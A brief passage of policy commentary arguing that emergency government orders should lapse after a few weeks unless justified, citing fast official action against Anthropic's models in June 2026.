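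Emergency orders should lapse completely after a few weeks unless the government can justify the analogy behind them. Officials who act within a day, as they did against Anthropic's models in June 2026, will use whatever legal power is available and have no time to compare precedents.
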